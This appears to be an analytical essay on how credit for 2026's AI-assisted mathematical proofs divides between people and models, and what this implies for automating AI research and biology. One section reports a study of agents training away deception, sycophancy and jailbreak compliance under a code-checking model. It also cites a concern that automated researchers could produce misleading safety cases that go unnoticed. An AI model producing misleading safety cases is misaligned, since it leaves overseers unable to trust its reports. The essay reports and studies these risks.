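- **Choosing the problem.** Most open problems defeat current models, so someone who picks one within reach saves a lot of failed attempts.
- **Choosing the version.** Someone has to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and whether to start with a special case.
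- **Suggesting a method.** Telling a model to try algebraic number theory on the unit distance problem would have given away most of the answer.
- **Steering midway.** A person can tell a model to drop one idea, return to another or read a particular paper.
- **Picking among outputs.** If a model produces a hundred attempts and an expert spots the promising one, the expert has made a mathematical judgement.
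- **Checking.** This includes finding gaps as well as confirming the final proof.
- **Writing up.** Someone turns the argument into a form that other mathematicians can use.

The table sorts the best-known results of 2026 by who made these decisions. The evidence ranges from full transcripts to one participant's recollection.

| Result | What people decided | What AI decided | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
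| Cycle double cover conjecture | The problem and the prompt, which encouraged persistence | The argument | OpenAI published the prompt |
| Jacobian conjecture | Alpöge chose to work on it with Claude, and others checked the answer | A share of the search for the map | Alpöge's announcement and press reports |
| Two thirds of the zeta zeros | The problem, when to keep going and the target of two thirds | The methods, most of the checking and the first draft | Anthropic's transcripts and logs |
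| Navier–Stokes problem | The problems and versions, and when to pool ideas | The argument and the Lean proof | OpenAI's post and interviews |
| Riemann hypothesis | The problem, the simpler setting and much of the steering | The later steps, including a crucial suggestion | Alpöge's statement |
| Invariant subspace problem | Confirmation of the argument and some of the wording | The argument | A note in the paper |

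### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a four-page statement with his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement's main passages. The timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with an argument in OpenAI's October release that Alpöge recognized as related to Stepanov's method, a technique from the late 1960s.

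Stepanov's method applies to a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had long since proved, in which finite number systems replace the ordinary numbers. The task there is to show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. You construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero with multiplicity m, which roughly means that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when you count each one with its multiplicity. If there are N solutions, then

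mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

A higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit on N. But whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it is hard to see what multiplicity could mean for them. Alpöge compares the difficulty to "differentiating whole numbers".

By his account, he first worked with Claude to combine two quite different ideas in a much simpler problem of the same kind. One of the ideas was itself new. He then guided the search to the part of the real problem that most resembled the simpler one, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him.

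He singles out a suggestion about theta lifts, standard operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could take the place of one unit of multiplicity, and the toy problem had led the pair to consider applying several in a row. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X. When X is a million, that means a thousand lifts.

Alpöge says he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, the theory that the later steps rely on. For some of those steps he could only paraphrase a summary that Claude had written, and he says he still has to learn parts of the proof. Claude also compiled the timeline.

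The account is plausible, but it is one participant's recollection. Alpöge has a reason to praise Claude, because he works for the company that sells it, and a reason to remember his own part favorably, because he had hoped to solve this problem since he was a student. A transcript of the six weeks would show how specific his guidance was. This matters because a hint such as "Look for something like multiplicity here" leaves Claude much more to find than a page of formulas does.

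People have barely started writing up the proof. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to it the day after the announcement and expanded it to 265 pages a day later, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't prove any of them outright. Alpöge also plans to write up the argument himself, and expects other people to simplify it a great deal.

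### The invariant subspace problem

People seem to have had a smaller part in the invariant subspace result. The five-page paper Anthropic posted on 2 December has one author, "Claude, Anthropic". Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that, according to the paper's closing note, an internal research model obtained the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the wording. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not named the exact model.

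On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read and drew on a construction from OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's model had been looking for an operator T with no hyperinvariant subspaces, which are subspaces that every operator commuting with T maps into themselves. That is an easier goal, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant subspaces.

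Both constructions build T out of blocks, each of which acts on a finite number of dimensions. OpenAI's model kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with T. A projection P leaves every point of some subspace where it is and flattens everything else onto that subspace. If x is in the subspace, then x = Px, and because P and T commute,

Tx = TPx = PTx.

The right-hand side is a projected point, so Tx is in the subspace too. Every projection of this kind therefore gives T an invariant subspace, which a counterexample to the full problem must not have. OpenAI's construction worked for its own purpose, but nobody could use it unchanged for the harder, full problem.

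Claude replaced the projections by joining copies of the same block with small perturbations, and then showed that any invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction. This new idea was good and decisive, but it was a smaller step than one might expect from the problem's long history.

It would help to know how Claude came to read the construction. If a member of staff picked it out of OpenAI's 722 papers, that was a substantial hint about the method, but if Claude found it in a literature search, Claude deserves the credit for seeing that it was relevant. The closing note describes what staff did after 14 November, but it would also help to know what else they did before then, such as choosing the problem.

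The construction also suggested that some operator on a Hilbert space has no invariant subspace, whereas earlier work had suggested the opposite. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every such operator has one, but withdrew it after a gap was found. In 2023 Per Enflo and Charles Neville independently posted proofs of the same claim. Go Check Yourself notes that these can't be right if Anthropic's theorem is. A mathematician who trusted the experts' recent attempts would probably have tried to prove a false statement.

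This time people could read the proof immediately. Terence Tao spent more than an hour going through it on video and accepted it, with a reservation about relying on computer verification, according to *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* (Lausson, 2026). Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

### The Jacobian and cycle double cover conjectures

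The person's and the model's contributions to the Jacobian counterexample are harder to separate. Smithsonian magazine reports that Alpöge, who is also at Harvard, had Claude working on the conjecture during the World Cup final. How much he contributed to the search depends on what he asked Claude to look for.

The most valuable instruction would have been simply to look for a counterexample. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a map with a non-zero Jacobian determinant has an inverse in a small region around each point. For the maps in the conjecture, these local inverses were supposed to fit together into one polynomial inverse. This is true in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero slope is a straight line. Anyone who hoped to disprove the conjecture had to bet that it fails in some higher dimension, even though nobody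 had found a counterexample in decades.

Checking the counterexample needed almost no judgement. A polynomial map of this kind has no polynomial inverse exactly when it sends two different points to the same place. A sceptic therefore only has to calculate the determinant, confirm that it is constant, and put two points into the formulas to see that they give the same result. The check is the same whether the map came from a brilliant idea, a long computer search or a lucky guess, so the counterexample by itself is little evidence of who found it or how.

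The prompt OpenAI published for the cycle double cover conjecture encouraged the agents to persist. This encouragement contained no graph theory, but it may have helped, because a model that has learned that a problem is famous and unsolved may summarize partial results and stop. The proof was short and used familiar methods, and an agent that gave up early could easily have missed it.

In Anthropic's August work on the zeta function, Jarred Sumner mostly sent Claude variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". Anthropic writes that this seems to have helped Claude get past its initial doubts that it could make meaningful progress. Sumner also asked for new ideas and set the target of two thirds, but he supplied no method for reaching it.

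Neither case shows how much the encouragement mattered. Both companies could test this cheaply by running the same model on the same problem many times, half with an encouraging prompt and half with a neutral one. If the encouraged runs succeed more often only because they last longer, then a harness that prevents the agents from stopping early would work as well as encouragement.

### Grading autonomy

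These results could be graded simply as mostly human, shared, or essentially autonomous. The Riemann proof is clearly shared. The two-thirds theorem is close to autonomous, since Sumner contributed persistence and a target but no mathematics. The invariant subspace proof belongs in the same grade if staff only checked and edited it, but would move towards shared if they chose OpenAI's construction for Claude to read. Navier–Stokes falls between shared and autonomous, because people at OpenAI decided when to pool the agents' ideas. The Jacobian counterexample is hard to grade, because an explicit map gives no evidence of who thought of it.

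Giving each result a single grade loses a lot of information. Suppose one mathematician chooses an excellent problem and then leaves the model alone, while another gives a model a routine problem along with the key lemma. Both results might be graded as shared, but only the first shows that the model can find a key idea.

It is more useful to ask when a person last added mathematical information, because everything after that point is evidence of what the model can do without help, as long as the account is accurate. That point was arguably when Sumner set the target for the two-thirds theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, it was probably some time before the final stage, when Alpöge had found the right setting and Claude took over.

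### Whether experts supply the decisive ideas

Models may mostly work out the details of ideas that their expert users already had. Alpöge, for example, was involved in the Jacobian counterexample, the Riemann proof and three results about fluids, which would be a surprising coincidence if it made no difference who used the models.

Three attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis allow a rough comparison. Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, got no proof from Claude in August, and OpenAI reported none from its agents in September. Alpöge, a number theorist who had prepared for this problem since he was a student, started in October and had a proof within six weeks.

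But Alpöge had advantages besides expertise. He had OpenAI's October results, which included the argument he started from, and he may have had a stronger model than Sumner did. He also worked for much longer than Sumner, who did two sessions in August. Any of these could explain the difference, although Alpöge's account makes it likely that his judgement mattered. Many people could have read OpenAI's argument, but he saw that it resembled Stepanov's and knew what was missing.

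The argument that experts supply the ideas is weak for less famous problems. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt to one agent. GPT-6 Astra also solved problems in tests by Epoch AI and First Proof, where no expert user could have supplied the ideas.

Descriptions of a prompt aren't always complete. Tristan Buckmaster says he was at first told that OpenAI's model had received only the Navier–Stokes problem statement, and that this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's account includes follow-up prompts. Judging whether a result came from the problem statement alone requires the full set of prompts, including any that people wrote after the first attempts failed.

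Experts also contribute by choosing problems, even when they don't suggest methods. Alpöge praises the taste of the people at OpenAI who chose what their models worked on. He writes that he became convinced AI would solve Navier–Stokes after working through one of their earlier results, on the Ehrhart conjecture, and seeing how the model handled a difficult equation. Making such a forecast takes knowledge of both the mathematics and the models.

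### Why it helps to know that a problem is solvable

Claude Fable's replication of half of OpenAI's August results also tests the expert argument. Claude worked from a generic prompt, so it evidently didn't need an expert to explain the methods, but it benefited from OpenAI's choice of problems.

Choosing the right problems to try can greatly reduce the number of attempts. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of 4,000 problems. If another company knew which 234 these were, but nothing about the proofs, it could skip the remaining 3,766 and run about a seventeenth as many attempts.

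A simple model shows how this knowledge affects a single problem. Let q be the probability that the problem is within a model's reach, and let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds if it is. The next attempt then succeeds with probability

q × p.

If both are 1%, the next attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the problem, which may not be worth paying for. If a similar model has already solved it, q is close to 100% and the chance rises to about 1 in 100, even though the model and the problem haven't changed.

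The difference grows with every failure. After 100 failed attempts, someone who started with q at 1% should lower it to about 0.4%, and would probably give up. Someone who knows the problem is within reach has learned only that solving it takes some luck. If they plan on 100 attempts, their chance of success before the first one is 63%.

An announcement that a problem has been solved usually also gives hints about the solution. If it says that a conjecture was disproved, other researchers know to stop looking for a proof, and if it says that the solution takes five pages, they know that a long theory isn't necessary. It also helps to know which company made the announcement. If a rival's model solved the problem last week, a model of about the same strength has a good chance of solving it too. A solution that took a human genius ten years would be little evidence that a model could solve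 the problem in an afternoon.

Models can also miss this kind of clue. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as not treating the question as evidence that someone might already have a proof. For example, if people were 100 times as likely to ask when a proof existed, being asked should have raised the estimate from 0.05% to almost 5%.

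Even a false hint can be useful. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's September run was wrong, but one of the problems it led the researchers to try turned out to be solvable with AI.

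## What carries over to AI research

The AI systems that solved open problems in 2026 nearly always started from a question that a mathematician had stated precisely. Much of the research that makes AI models better doesn't start from a precise question. Someone who wants a model to plan better has to decide what better planning means, which ideas to try and how much computing power to use on each. Other parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, are much more like proving a theorem.

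### How AI research differs from mathematics

Open mathematical problems suit AI agents for several reasons. The goal stays fixed; the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has meant the same thing since 1859. A computer can check the answer. Most attempts are cheap, perhaps a few hundred dollars each. The agent needs no experiments, so it never has to wait for their results. Somebody has also already decided that the question is worth answering.

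Kernel optimization has nearly all of these features. A kernel here is unrelated to Lean's kernel; it is a small program that performs a basic operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying matrices. The goal is the same output in less time, and an agent can test a new version against the old one in seconds. This test is weaker than a proof, because a faulty kernel may give the right answer on every input the agent tries, but the agent can run the test thousands of times. Models are already very good at similar work. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude made the code in one of Anthropic's tests run 52 times faster, while skilled humans made it run four times faster. Code that experts have tuned for years presumably leaves less room for improvement.

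A lot of ordinary engineering is similar, as long as somebody can write down what the program should do. Some theory is similar too. Lean can check a proof that a training method always settles on a stable answer, just as it can check any other proof. But such proofs usually rely on simplifying assumptions, and it takes experiments to find out whether the method helps a real language model.

Large training runs share almost none of these features. Each one uses a great many chips for weeks or months, and a disappointing result rarely shows which of many decisions was wrong. Research directions are even harder to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened if the team had chosen differently.

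| Kind of work | Fixed goal | Automatic check | Cost of an attempt | Experiments | Question already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem in mathematics | Yes | Yes, in Lean | Usually low | None | Yes |
| Faster kernel | Yes | Yes, by running and timing it | Low | Seconds or minutes | Yes |
| Well-specified engineering | Mostly | Partly, with tests | Low | Usually short | Yes |
| Theorem about a training method | Yes | Yes, in Lean | Low | Only to see whether it matters in practice | Sometimes |
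| Better benchmark score for a small model | Yes | Yes, but the score can mislead | Low | Minutes or hours | Yes |
| Large training run | Partly | Partly, and late | Very high | Weeks or months | No |
| Choice of research direction | No | No | Varies | Often long | No |

What the results of 2026 show about automating research depends on the kind of task, not on whether the subject is mathematics or AI research. Mathematicians also have to decide which theories to build, and the results are little evidence that a model could do this for them.

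Failure also does less damage in mathematics than in AI research. OpenAI's model made no progress on about 91% of the problems it attempted for the October release, but the company could ignore those failures because a correct proof is valuable by itself. A lab that builds a bad idea into a large training run may waste the whole run.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude agents a research task with most of the advantages of mathematics. The task was in alignment, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend. The agents had to reduce ten known failures in small models with about two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These failures included deception, sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that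 trick a model into helping with something harmful). Public benchmarks already existed for many such failures.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another Claude model read the code to make sure the method used no test data and did not just copy a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the small model, and a separate program scored it.

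The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If 1 is a perfect score, this is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore gets 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, so the agents could not succeed by focusing on one and ignoring the rest. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

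For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The agents' success therefore depended partly on people building several good benchmarks for each failure.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The agents' result was also the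 best of roughly 150 methods with noisy scores, so it is likely to include some luck.

A more informative comparison in the study is between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When agents need almost no resources to test ideas, an expert's suggestion of where to start doesn't seem to help much.

The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each. Five of them working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training. One human researcher, paid $150 an hour, cost $1,200 for eight hours.

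People still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research is dangerous to automate where people cannot easily check the results. Its main concern is the safety case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe to use. Automated researchers could produce a catastrophically misleading one without intending to deceive. No current benchmark can measure how a much more capable future model will behave, so a mistake in a safety case could easily go unnoticed. Having more agents review the safety case may not help much if they are copies of one model, since copies made nearly the same mistake in the Fermat project.

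### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, a task with no automatic check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

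Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other work. With only 92 pairs, each percentage could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow.

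A model can evidently be very good at other work and still judge research proposals poorly. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar contrast in the everyday use of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. He finds it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Small differences in judgement add up when a lab has many ideas and little computing power. Suppose there are eight proposals and enough money for one. A judge compares them in a knockout tournament, so the best proposal has to win three comparisons. If it wins each with probability 0.77, it wins the tournament 46% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, it wins 22% of the time. Picking at random would select it 12.5% of the time.

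Some of the models' weakness may be easy to fix. Fable agreed with the researcher on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. On those, according to Baig and colleagues, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, even though they were instructed not to. Fable's overall agreement with the researcher also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think.

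The test is also limited because it measures agreement with opinions. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were better. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and the 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. Good judgement about research is evidently rare or hard to measure in people as well. *TastyBench* avoids opinions by asking models which papers will gain citations fastest. Models did badly at this too, but *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

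### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These experiments test single tasks, whereas METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied a whole company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those that a computer or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

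METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed,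 and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

The public models alone are also consistent with a single large jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no lasting change in pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models make this unlikely, because they continue the steeper trend. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in pace also fits well. That increase is within METR's stated uncertainty, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

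METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, so if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80%. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

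Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and other key measures. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's judgment of how much of it is due to AI.

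One reason to trust METR's judgement is that it took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Another is that it said publicly that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement more than it would like. But METR depends on AI companies for future access. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

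A doubled pace on well-specified tasks, the ones most like mathematics, may also overstate progress in general. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published several other figures, which vary widely because they measure different things. According to Infobae's report on the company's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development Claude had led.

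| Measure | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | Over 45 times as much | Anthropic's records |
| Speed of employees' own work with the best internal model, October 2026 | 12 times as fast | Employees' votes in informal polls |
| Share of research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
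| Improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast | METR's judgement |

The amount of code is the least informative measure, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. The twelvefold figure comes from Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of a staff survey, objecting to the small sample and question wording. It also cited its own research showing that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

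The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's models, not by employees or an outside group, of how much of the work Claude had led under human supervision. Models may overrate a model's work. The figure also depends on what counts as leading. An agent that runs many routine tests may do more of the work by volume than the person who chose the question, but contribute much less to the result. The increase since February is more convincing than the 26% itself, because a constant bias would have affected both months, provided Anthropic rated them the same way.

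METR was more cautious about autonomy. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could soon.

Anthropic's public statements have also lagged behind its private estimates. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

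### The bottleneck formula

Engineers can write 45 times as much code while the models improve only twice as fast, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 for programming and 50 for waiting on training runs. If AI makes the programming 100 times faster, the programming takes half a day, but the project still takes 50.5 days, which is only 1.98 times as fast as before.

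In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share sped up (f) | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
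| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, code awaiting human review piled up and review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula can also reconcile the employees' estimate with METR's. If people worked 12 times faster and the whole process went twice as fast, their work must originally have taken up about 55% of the time needed to improve a model. The Decoder describes a scenario in which Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000. By the same formula, AI would have to speed up at least 99% of a project to make the whole project 100 times faster.

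The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but METR's interviews suggest that they do more of whatever becomes quicker. If the extra work is useful, progress can exceed the formula's limit. The formula also assumes that tasks happen one after another, but a researcher who works on a second project while a model trains for the first loses less time to waiting. On the other hand, the formula measures work rather than discoveries, and if good ideas become harder to find, twice the work will produce less than twice the progress.

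Limits on computing power belong mostly to the slow share, 1 − f. If researchers come up with ten times as many ideas but have the same number of chips, most of the ideas will wait in a queue. AI can shorten the queue by making kernels faster. A kernel that takes 20% less time lets the same chips do 25% more work. Agents can also design smaller experiments or skip those that are unlikely to succeed, though choosing which to skip requires the kind of judgement that TASTE measures.

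*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a more flexible model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her model, a developer makes progress by using more training compute and by finding better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four requires three from better methods, so researchers must find them three times as fast.

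Researchers also need computing power to test their methods. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With no extra compute for experiments, discovering methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. On this view, a doubled pace is a sign that researchers can do dramatically more, roughly as if each had ten days for every day that passes.

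The two models' estimates are similar for today but very different for the future. The table uses f = 50% in the bottleneck formula, assumes that compute and methods contribute equally in Cotra's model, and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Overall speed-up, bottleneck formula | Overall speed-up, Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1.8 | 2.2 |
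| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Both predictions for a twelvefold speed-up are well within METR's range of uncertainty, so the doubled pace doesn't show which model is better. If the bottleneck formula is right and f is 50%, Anthropic has almost reached its maximum speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding favours Cotra's model, or a much larger f, but Anthropic redacted the details.

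### Whether mathematics is a preview

The first reason to think that mathematics foreshadows automated AI research is that much of that research is well specified. Models already write most of Anthropic's code, and the automated alignment researchers found good training methods in two days. Where attempts take little time and compute, agents can also make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and keeping what works.

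AI research also has the advantage that its results can speed up the next round of research, which is mostly not true of mathematics. A faster kernel shortens every later experiment that uses it, and a better training method produces a better research agent. The proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem did not make the agents that found it faster or more capable.

The models' weak judgement hasn't prevented the speed-up so far, either. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled during a year in which almost every model scored near chance on TASTE. People could still choose the research directions while AI did more of the work that followed.

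The opposing argument is that this arrangement may not go much further, because as AI speeds up everything else, choosing directions and waiting for large training runs take up more of the remaining time. The mathematical results provide no evidence about either. OpenAI's agents could pursue both answers to the Navier–Stokes question at once and use Lean to check whether a proof was right. A lab, by contrast, can't test every promising idea in a full-sized model, and it may take months to discover that it chose badly. Being good at other work also doesn't seem to give a model good judgement about research, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE.

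The mathematical results are therefore a good guide to the engineering and small experiments in AI research, but a poor one to the decisions about what to build. How much those decisions limit progress depends largely on whether small experiments predict results in large models. If they do, agents can test thousands of ideas in small experiments and use only the best in a large run, which would make AI research much more like mathematics. If they often don't, someone still has to guess which ideas will work at full size. The alignment methods that held up in models 4.7 times larger are mildly encouraging, but the leading models are far larger still. Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress would be much better evidence, but METR, which has seen them, can't publish them.

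## What carries over to experimental sciences

AI labs can run most of their experiments on their own computers. In biology and medicine, a computer can predict that a protein will stick to a virus or that a drug will help a patient, but somebody has to make the protein or treat the patient to test the prediction. No program can certify these predictions the way Lean certifies a proof. Teams of agents have begun to work in biology, and their results show which parts of a discovery computers can speed up.

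### A search through viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unfamiliar system of genes in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Part of it resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. CRISPR includes an array, a row of repeated DNA sequences with different snippets between them. The cell copies the snippets into RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and each RNA guides an enzyme to cut matching DNA. Scientists can therefore choose where to cut by supplying their own RNA.

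Anthropic's biologists asked Claude Mythos 5 to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and that agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input. It used 215.6 million tokens, about a six-hundredth of the Navier–Stokes total. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

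An agent made the discovery away from its main line of search. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system matched them and looked for earlier papers. Ordinary search software would probably have missed the pattern. Such software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's preprint on the search. A human expert can notice other oddities, but can't read billions of sequences.

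Anthropic calls the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Much of what it knows about ART comes from computation alone:

| Claim about ART | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats | Computer analysis of DNA databases |
| The array has none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR | Computer analysis of DNA databases |
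| RNA from the array can make up 8% of a virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection | Computer analysis of data from a published experiment |
| The array produces a set of distinct short RNAs | Experiments in Anthropic's laboratory |
| The enzyme is active and works on these RNAs | Not yet shown |
| What the system does for the virus | Unknown |

Genes that stay next to each other in many genomes often work together, so the computer analysis is good evidence that ART is a real system. But it can't show what the system does. People have to find that out in the lab, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that human scientists perform all of its lab work.

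ART attracted attention because, according to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems share its features, and scientists can program all of them to cut, copy or paste DNA. ART may be programmable too, but so far the argument for this rests on its resemblance to those systems. A human-led search produced a more complete result. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that Feng Zhang's team found a family called TIGR-Tas, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria, which, like ART, has regularly spaced repeats. The team then showed that the repeats encode RNA guides, which Anthropic has not shown for ART.

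### The complaint from Copenhagen

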